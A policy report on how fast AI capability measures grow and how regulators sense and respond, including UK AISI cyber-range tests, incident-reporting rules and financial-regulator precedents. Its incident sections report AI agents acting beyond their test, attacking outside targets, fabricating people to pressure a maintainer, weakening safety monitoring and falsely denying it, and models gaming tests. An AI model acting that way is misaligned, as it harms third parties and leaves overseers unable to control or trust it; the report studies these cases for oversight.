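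The straight-line growth of Epoch's index is compatible with the exponential growth of METR's time horizon. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, which is between the recent and long-run rates for the time horizon. This only modestly corroborates the two measures, because both depend on how the same models perform on tests, and the conversion may have changed since the launch.

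### Why neither trend measures risk

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and much real work has neither property. The November update added tasks that need more judgement, and models did poorly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Time horizons also differ between fields. METR reported in its January note that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen.

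Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this objection most strongly. Using data from inside two AI companies, he calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's and Epoch's measures, at an 80% success rate, are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. If that continues, the gap that regulators face will grow more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. However, the growth data cover only four months at one company, and the companies may define a task differently from METR. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also suggests that benchmarks overstate AI's current ability, though it does not support the claim about slower growth. Six models, including the two that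 top Epoch's index, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Even a perfect measure of ability would leave out much of what makes a model dangerous, including who can use it, what it has access to and which safeguards surround it. Bogaart and colleagues report in the Epoch newsletter that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Until recently, such attacks took considerable time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model. The danger to Firefox users grew because an existing ability became cheap and widely available. A chart of the best model's score would not show that change. Epoch also acknowledges that a specialised model may be very capable in its own field and still get a low score on the index, so a regulator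 worried about biological weapons could learn little from the index.

### The arithmetic of falling behind

If a measure doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a lag of L months. The table compares the recent doubling time of 3.6 months with a slow case of seven months.

| Lag | Growth if D = 3.6 months | Growth if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
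| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 11 times |
| 48 months | 10,000 times | 116 times |

If a regulator writes a rule with one-hour tasks in mind and the rule takes effect a year later, the leading models would by then have a horizon of about ten hours at the faster rate. This assumes that the trend continues, which is hard to picture in the bottom row. Growth of 10,000 times from today's longest horizons would mean tasks that take a person more than a century of working time, and nobody has a clear idea of what such a task would be. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. If the true figure were 10% longer or shorter than 3.6 months, growth over 24 months would be about 67 or 170 times, respectively.

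The same multiple of task length can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each multiple, so the problem affects past time horizons more than those of today's leading models.

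The formula is a rough guide, but it implies that at the faster rate, every 3.6 months a regulator cuts from its lag halves the growth it has to catch up with, whichever of the four parts it shortens. The evidence behind a rule also keeps getting older after the rule takes effect. If a regulator needs 12 months to respond and revises its rules every 24, the old rule will be based on three-year-old evidence just before it is replaced. At the faster rate, growth over those three years is a factor of about 1,000.

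However, a shorter lag is not always better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Taking time to check whether a reported ability is real can save a regulator from having to undo a bad rule. The regulator benefits much less when a finished test report waits months for a meeting.

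### Which rules go out of date

In 2011 Gary Marchant, a law professor, and his co-editors published a book on what they called the pacing problem, the growing gap between emerging technologies and the law that governs them. The problem does not apply to every AI rule, because a rule goes out of date when something it depends on changes, and many legal duties depend on very little that changes.

Thresholds based on computing power become outdated quickly. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a figure the Commission can revise. California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. These thresholds are easy to check and can apply before anyone has tested the model, but computation is an indirect measure of ability, and the relation between the two keeps changing. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level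 of ability every year, then after three years developers could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computation, and their models would fall outside the rule.

Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it answers. California's law counts later training towards its threshold but not the computing power a model uses while it answers. Xavier (2026) concludes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. The paper offers no new data, but its reasoning is sound.

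Tests named in law become outdated even faster. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the version with much longer tasks came out in November. A law requiring the older set would have made developers run a test that could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Tests can also become less reliable in a way that new tasks won't fix. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

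Rules that require developers to report incidents, keep records and show them to inspectors stay useful for much longer. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both deadlines make just as much sense when models improve. However, a company can report only what it has noticed. Incident categories written for chatbots also need updating for agents, but the regulator can often do that by changing a form or issuing guidance, without new legislation.

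A durable duty is often weakest in the clause that determines who has to obey it. California's reporting duty could stay unchanged for decades, but it binds only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If a company can one day build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, that law will not require it to report what goes wrong.

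## Finding out what new models can do

The EU's first draft rules on general-purpose AI came 18 months after OpenAI described GPT-3 in a public paper. To react sooner, regulators need regular ways to learn what new models can do. Governments now have six in some form: tests before release, repeated tests on a fixed scale, formal requests for information, incident reports, channels for whistleblowers, and monitoring of models in use. These methods provide different information, and most of them depend on the companies that build the models.

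### Testing before release

Capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, are most useful to governments before a model's release, while the developer can still add safeguards or delay the launch. Testers need access to the unreleased model, preferably a version without the filters that block dangerous requests, because a test with the filters on mainly measures how well the filters work.

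The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gets this access from companies voluntarily. The EU AI Office can demand it, but not routinely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can evaluate a model, and require access to it and its source code, when a company's documents leave questions open or when the EU's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. According to the European Commission, developers must also notify the office when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it should at least know which of these models are coming.

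A test before release can miss an ability by chance. A model that can break into a simulated network one time in ten would fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and the testers might conclude that it lacks the ability. The developer may also keep improving the model after the test, or let its own staff use it for months before the launch. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

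### Repeating the same test

A single test measures a model's ability at one point in time. To measure how fast abilities are growing, an oversight body has to give successive models the same test under the same conditions. This requires continued access to the leading models, and if a developer withdraws, its later models will be missing from the results.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes a series of this kind. AISI calculates a time horizon as METR does, but only for hacking tasks and at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a cyber time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI gives every model the same 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per task, which keeps the results comparable over time.

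In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it didn't depend on one unusual result. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

By May the tasks were becoming too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps the scale usable, but the results understate what the models can do, since a real attacker can use as many tokens as they can pay for. An oversight body therefore needs to test models under fixed conditions to track the trend, and also under generous conditions to assess the danger.

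Developers' benchmarks can also become too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A far more capable successor could gain at most two points on the first and none on the second.

### The UK's simulated company networks

Hacking tasks usually test one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

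In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16 steps on average. AISI was wise to count steps, because on a pass-or-fail measure every earlier model would have scored zero, even the one that was already getting halfway.

The network was an easy target because nobody was defending it and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say how the model would perform against well-defended ones. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models.

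That happened within weeks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. The April version had been unable to complete Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. As AISI pointed out, a large jump in ability does not always require a new model. A rule that requires testing only when a company launches a new model would miss a jump like this one.

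In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reported that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range, Zero Energy. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find in its earlier ranges but not in Zero Energy, which follows many of the practices that security specialists recommend.

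On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over the Zero Energy cyber range's network in all 12 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had done so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. But at the doubling time AISI had estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would slightly more than double in the five months it took to build the range.

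Both successful models scored 100%, but the time and cost of their runs can still show which is better. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. These figures also help network defenders estimate who could afford such an attack.

Zero Energy still differed from a well-run company's network. It had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the private security company Irregular, reports no successful attacks by that model on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models therefore differed enormously on an unmonitored network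 but were almost equal in the skill that matters most on a monitored one. AISI's result is strong evidence about what the models can do on unmonitored networks, but much weaker evidence about monitored networks.

The test also let the government check a company's claims. OpenAI had said it could not rule out that its new model had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating for both models. Without the test, the government would have had to rely on OpenAI's own assessment, and OpenAI has commercial reasons both to play down a danger and to advertise a powerful product.

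### What the government learned, and when

| Date in 2026 | What AISI found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Cyber time horizons are doubling every 4.7 months | AISI publishes the estimate in May |
| April | A model can take over a small, weakly defended network | Ministers write to business leaders on 15 April, and Ofcom writes to essential services a week later |
| May | A later version of the same model completes both ranges | AISI announces that it is developing harder ones |
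| November | GPT-6.2 Astra takes over a hardened network in every run | AISI publishes the result on 1 December, and the NCSC responds the same day |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Only eight days later, the technology secretary and the security minister warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, passed the warning on to operators of essential services the following week.

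AISI's finding changed as other bodies reported it. According to Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses*, the ministers cited AISI's finding that the model was "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any it had assessed before. Ofcom wrote that the model was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. An operator deciding how much to spend on security could draw very different conclusions from these two descriptions. A testing body can prevent such discrepancies by supplying a short statement of each result for other agencies to quote.

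The autumn warning came later relative to the launch. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it in the middle of the month, and the results came out on 1 December. The government therefore had its evidence before the public had the model, but companies had to wait for it until more than two weeks after the tests. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) appeared the same day as the results, presumably because the NCSC had been involved from the start. Both warnings went to the potential victims of an attack, and AISI had no power to delay the model.

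The series can also help estimate when an ability will become available to everyone. AISI compares the leading closed models with open-weight ones, whose safeguards anyone can remove and which nobody can recall. In July it estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, released in October, matched a closed model from June on three new ranges. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, but governments rarely get such a specific deadline for preparing. AISI also needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, though it can't download the model before everyone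 else can.

### A government test that reached real people

AISI's own testing caused an incident in July. Its *Incident Report* describes an evaluation in which it gave seven models a hacking challenge 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' safeguards off. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

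The agents' actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the alert came three days after the actions began because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran.

AISI named several causes, including badly configured instructions that led the agent to treat some tasks as unsolvable within their intended scope. The most instructive is that AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had kept updating the tests but not the rules for running them safely. A testing body also needs a routine for updating those rules, such as reviewing them whenever a model completes a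 range for the first time.

The incident also interrupted the government's testing. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, introduced tighter network controls and live monitoring, and began to resume most testing at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was justified, but it lasted about two months. AISI had estimated in February that models' cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, and at that rate they grow by about a third in two months. A government that relies on one testing team should arrange in advance for another to take over its most urgent work.

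### Formal requests for information

A capability evaluation cannot show whether a company has a plan for incidents or protects its model from theft. To find out, a regulator has to ask for documents. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the EU AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one.

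The requests covered security and copyright practices, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. Those duties cover evaluating models, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Mätzler found the requests less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

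These requests have strong legal force because a company can be fined for not answering, or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. But a company can only disclose what it knows. If its engineers never tested whether a model would deceive them, even a complete and honest answer will contain nothing about it. The regulator must also know enough to ask the right question, and it can't fine a company for a misleading answer until it discovers that the answer was misleading. It therefore needs another source, such as a test or an employee, to check the answers against.

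Until August the office relied on technical compliance dialogues, which are informal discussions with developers about how they manage risk. The European Commission still calls these its "first tool of choice". A company may well be more candid in such a conversation than in a document its lawyers have approved, but it can also stop talking when the subject becomes awkward. A formal request prevents that, and it gets every company to answer the same questions. If the office repeats the requests every year, it can see which companies' practices have changed, and the requests become a sensing routine. Otherwise, the answers it has will become less accurate with every new model.

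### Incident reports

Regulators can learn from incident reports what has gone wrong outside the tests. California, New York and the EU all require the largest developers to file them, but differ on how soon a report is due and what a company has to report.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services (for an imminent risk, an authority such as the police) |
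| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | The new AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, AI Act | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU's code of practice adds precision to the European wording, which looks the vaguest on its own. The code is a negotiated document that sets out one accepted way to meet the legal duty. Companies that have signed it promise a first report within two days of learning about a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. A signatory may therefore have to report to Brussels well before its report is due in Sacramento. California's deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly may report very late.

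The definitions of a reportable incident exclude more than the reporting deadlines do. California's "critical safety incidents" fall into four groups. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

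### The OpenAI incidents

Misbehavior by OpenAI's agents tested these rules in 2026. *Fortune* reported in "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents" that the company had published 19 such cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The public therefore learned of most cases at least three and a half months after they happened.

In June, one of the agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (2026). A 72-hour reporting deadline might not have alerted the government any sooner. If the company found the breach only in September, while going through old logs, it could have met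 every deadline in the table and still told the authorities three months after it happened.

California's law might not have required a report, since the breach apparently injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage. Even if it had, the report would have gone to a California emergency office, which has no duty to alert the government of the country where the harm occurred. The state keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only an anonymised annual summary. Australia's data breach law requires notification from the organisation that held the data, which must first discover the breach. None of these laws clearly requires the developer to tell the victim.

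The attack on Hugging Face in July is a harder legal case. It was serious by any ordinary standard, but whether it was a critical safety incident under California law is debatable. Nobody was hurt, so only the clause on deception seems relevant. OpenAI could say that the attack happened during an evaluation of hacking skills, while a prosecutor could answer that the evaluation was not designed to provoke the model into deceiving the company. In Europe, a company might argue that its duties had not begun, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But the code of practice covers a model's whole life, including before release, and lists cyberattacks among the incidents its signatories must report.

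California's clause on deception comes closest to two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. This looks like deception that subverts monitoring, but OpenAI suggested that it could be harmless over-persistence. The law also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, and OpenAI is the first to judge whether its own agents' behaviour meets that requirement.

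A regulator that wants early warnings should ask for reports of near misses as well as disasters. AISI's incident in July caused no known harm, yet AISI considered it the first time that risks from autonomy and deception had appeared so clearly in the real world without anyone prompting them. A definition of reportable incidents based on harm would have excluded it. Short monthly lists of near misses in a standard format, with full reports only for serious cases, would partly address the usual objection that a lower threshold would flood a small office with trivial reports. Legislators could also require developers to review their agents' logs at fixed intervals, which would limit how long an incident can go unnoticed.

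### Whistleblowers and monitoring

Employees may know about an incident that their company decided not to report, or a test result that managers ignored. Mätzler reported that the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. California's law forbids retaliation against employees who work on safety risks and report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

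Whistleblowing channels need legal protection more than technical access, and even legal protection may not persuade people who have a lot to lose. Vox reported in 2024 that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. An anonymous report can also be easy to trace, because few people could have made it. And whistleblowers can't report an incident that nobody in the company has noticed. The channels are most valuable as a check on the other routines, because a company answering a formal request has to consider that somebody may contradict its answer.

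Monitoring models in use can reveal forms of misuse that no tester thought of. Developers currently do almost all of this monitoring because they hold the records of what customers ask and what the models do. OpenAI, for example, has expanded its monitoring of accounts it considers high-risk and applies stricter limits to them. A financial regulator can watch trading for itself, but no AI oversight body has a comparable view of how people use AI models. Giving a regulator that view would require a new legal power and strong privacy protection, because the records include people's medical questions and companies' secrets. A more modest option would be for developers to report regularly how many attacks they blocked and how many accounts they closed, and for the regulator to have the right to inspect a sample.

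Neither arrangement would cover open-weight models. Someone who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own computers leaves no record with Moonshot AI, and a regulator will usually hear about an attack only if the victim notices and reports it.

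## Evidence from financial regulators

Financial regulators took months to explain a 2010 market crash that lasted minutes. They built much of their ability to monitor trading only after that crash.

### Reconstructing the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 9% and regained much of the loss within half an hour. A few shares briefly traded for a penny. By then, computers were placing and cancelling orders in fractions of a second on many competing exchanges, and no agency had a combined record of this activity.

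The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in shares and options, investigated the "flash crash" with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date). Their staff published an analysis on 30 September, 21 weeks after the crash, and traced the collapse to one large automated sale of futures when traders were already nervous. Much of the delay came before any analysis could start. In Markets Media's *SEC Has MIDAS Touch*, an SEC official recalled that finding data and reconstructing events took many weeks and involved dozens of people at one time or another.

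The 2010 report's explanation was also incomplete, because it did not identify Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015 the American authorities charged him with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year.

### A small purchase and a large mandate

The SEC responded to the crash by starting two data systems within weeks of each other. It bought the Market Information Data Analytics System (MIDAS) for its own staff, and it ordered the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which was meant to track every order from when it was placed until it was executed or cancelled.

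| | MIDAS | Consolidated Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Contract awarded in June 2012 | Rule adopted in July 2012 |
| In use | 2013 | Complete in July 2024 |
| Cost | $2.5 million for the first year | Annual budget of $248 million for 2025, cut to $156 million for 2026 |
| Who had to act | The SEC and one supplier | Exchanges and thousands of trading firms |
| What it shows | Orders and trades that the exchanges publish | The full path of each order across markets |

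The award notice for MIDAS, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Market Data Solution* (2012), names Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading company, as the supplier. According to the SEC's *MIDAS* (2024), the system collects about a billion records a day from the 13 national share exchanges, each time-stamped to the microsecond. Staff can use them to rebuild the order book, the list of all offers to buy and sell a share at each price. The official quoted by Markets Media thought that assembling the data for another flash crash would take a few days or less. This is the SEC's estimate of its own system, but it is plausible because the records are already in one place.

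The project moved quickly because the technology and data already existed. American Banker's *SEC to Monitor Stock Markets in Real Time* reported that Tradeworx had already built the kind of system the SEC wanted. The exchanges already sold the data to traders, so the SEC needed no new rule and no cooperation from the firms it regulates. The SEC also created an Office of Analytics and Research to oversee the system, and expected about two dozen staff to use it at first, many of them programmers who could search large amounts of market data. In dynamic capabilities theory, this means the SEC improved its sensing and reconfigured itself at the same time. The system is still running 13 years later.

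The purchase had two drawbacks. WatersTechnology's *Regulators Take Aim at Market Malfeasance with Industry-Supplied Surveillance System* pointed out that the SEC had hired a company under its own jurisdiction. The SEC also came to depend on businesses that could be sold. Markets Media's *MayStreet to Provide Data for MIDAS* (2019) reported that the contract passed to a new supplier when MayStreet bought the unit that ran the system. An AI oversight body that buys its tests from a company with ties to a developer would face both problems.

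MIDAS is also seriously limited because it shows what happened but often not who was responsible. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that even combined market feeds don't let regulators follow an order through its whole life. The audit trail does this by linking the records of every firm that handles the order, and regulators use it to investigate manipulation like Sarao's. This slow system is their only source of order-level information across markets, and the SEC could not simply have bought that information.

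### Why the audit trail took twelve years

The SEC ordered the audit trail in 2012 and approved the industry's plan for it in 2016. The exchanges reported it complete in 2024. The choice of contractor doesn't explain the delay, because Thesys Technologies, the Tradeworx affiliate that came to run MIDAS, also won the contract for the audit trail in 2017. The exchanges replaced Thesys in 2019.

Much of the difficulty came from the number of organisations involved. In 2012 an executive at a trading technology supplier told American Banker that between 4,000 and 8,000 firms would have to adjust their systems and learn to describe their orders in a common language. The SEC had already dropped its demand for real-time reporting, which its chairman had said would cost $4 billion to set up and $2 billion a year to run.

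Data volumes then grew far beyond the plan. In 2016 the SEC expected about 14.6 trillion records a year and running costs of $55.8 million. In 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events, more than ten times the forecast, and its 2025 budget was over four times the estimate. The cost per million records was lower than expected, at about $1.60 instead of $3.80 or so. But the SEC had required a system whose workload depended on how often other people's computers placed orders, which it could not control.

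Funding for the Consolidated Audit Trail was also unsettled. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding plan that the SEC had approved in 2023 but left the audit trail in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). ThinkAdvisor's *Citadel Securities Wins Case on SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025) reported that the court found trading firms could end up paying the entire cost, because the plan let the exchanges pass on their share. Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* adds that the court considered the SEC's economic analysis out of date. A regulator that relies on a forecast of fast-growing activity can therefore lose in court because the forecast is outdated.

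The SEC approved a revised funding plan in March 2026, and opponents challenged it in the same court within days. In November the SEC proposed to end the industry's role. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) describes a plan for the SEC to run the audit trail itself with money from Congress and save more than $100 million a year. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The plan might well end the dispute between exchanges and brokers, but it would make the audit trail depend on annual decisions in Congress.

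Privacy objections also limited the audit trail. The SEC gradually let the exchanges remove personal information, and in January 2026 it dropped the remaining requirements to collect customers' details. Investigators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades, but they have to ask a broker for the name. The audit trail still doesn't cover futures, where the flash crash began, because a different agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates them. MIDAS does collect some futures data, because anyone can buy that data.

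### How a firm goes through the FCA's sandbox

A data system can show a regulator only what is already happening in the market. In 2016 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers, introduced a regulatory sandbox to learn about products before their general launch. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of a new product under limited or adjusted rules, and the FCA's was the first in finance to use the name.

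A firm first describes its product and the test it wants to run. The FCA checks that the product falls within its remit, is genuinely new and could benefit consumers, and that the firm needs a live test and is ready for one. A case officer then works out with the firm how many customers can take part, how long the trial lasts, what it measures, and what protects customers if the product fails. A firm that moves customers' money in a new way might have to promise a full refund if any of it goes missing.

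The legal arrangements vary with the firm. A start-up without a licence can get a restricted authorisation, which allows it to do only what the test requires. A licensed bank may need only individual guidance on how a rule applies to its product. The FCA can also waive some of its own rules, but not an Act of Parliament. It can also promise not to take enforcement action if the firm keeps to the agreed terms and deals openly with the regulator.

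Tests usually last up to six months, and the firm reports to its case officer throughout. At the end it submits a final report, which the FCA reviews. The firm may then drop the product, change it, or apply to have the restrictions on its licence lifted so that it can sell to everyone. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the FCA received 146 applications in the first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test. Since 2021 firms have been able to apply at any time.

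### Fundraising is not learning

The best-known study of the scheme is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche, first circulated in 2020 and published in 2024. It examines whether the sandbox helped financial technology companies raise money. The FCA picked promising firms that might have attracted investors anyway, so a simple comparison with other start-ups would be misleading. Cornelli and colleagues instead compared changes in funding for firms already in the sandbox with changes over the same period for firms that entered in later groups. They also compared sandbox firms with similar firms outside it.

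After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital than the comparison firms, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. The funding effect was stronger for smaller and younger firms, which investors know least about. Cornelli and colleagues take this as a sign that admission reduces investors' uncertainty about a firm and its regulatory costs.

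Comparing earlier with later entrants deals with much of the selection problem, since the FCA chose both, but it doesn't fully deal with timing. A company may apply to the sandbox when it is about to launch a product, which is also when it looks for funding, so some of the 15% could come from that timing rather than from the sandbox. Still, the comparison is much stronger evidence than a survey of satisfied participants would be.

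However, a rise in fundraising by sandbox firms provides evidence about the firms but little about the regulator. Investors may fund a sandbox firm because they see admission as a seal of approval, even if the case officer learned nothing from the test. A firm could also raise millions for a product that then harms its customers. For an AI oversight body, whose purpose is to detect and reduce risks, a rise in fundraising could even be a warning that companies value the scheme mainly as publicity.

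There appears to be no study of comparable quality on what the regulator learned or on consumers' safety. The closest is the FCA's own 2017 report, which found that around a third of the firms that tested in the first round used what they learned to change their business model significantly before a wider launch, and that about 90% were continuing towards one. It also described safeguards that the FCA had agreed with firms. The business model changes may have spared customers some harm, but the FCA was assessing its own scheme and had no comparison group. The 90% figure could mean that the tests improved the products, or that they were so easy that almost any firm could pass.

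Researchers probably measured funding because databases of investment rounds make it easy to count. A regulator could also measure what it learns. Before each test, the case officer could write down the questions the FCA wanted answered, and a reviewer could later check which answers had led to changes in guidance or supervision. To measure the effect on consumers, the FCA could compare complaints per thousand customers at former sandbox firms with those at similar firms that launched without a trial. Neither exercise would be expensive, and a new AI sandbox could build both into its application form.

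### The warnings about Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had far closer access to Silicon Valley Bank than a sandbox provides, and the bank still failed on 10 March 2023. Its assets had tripled between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited their cash. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. After it announced a loss on selling some of them, depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day and asked for another $100 billion the next. The initial estimate of the cost to the government's deposit insurance fund was about $20 billion.

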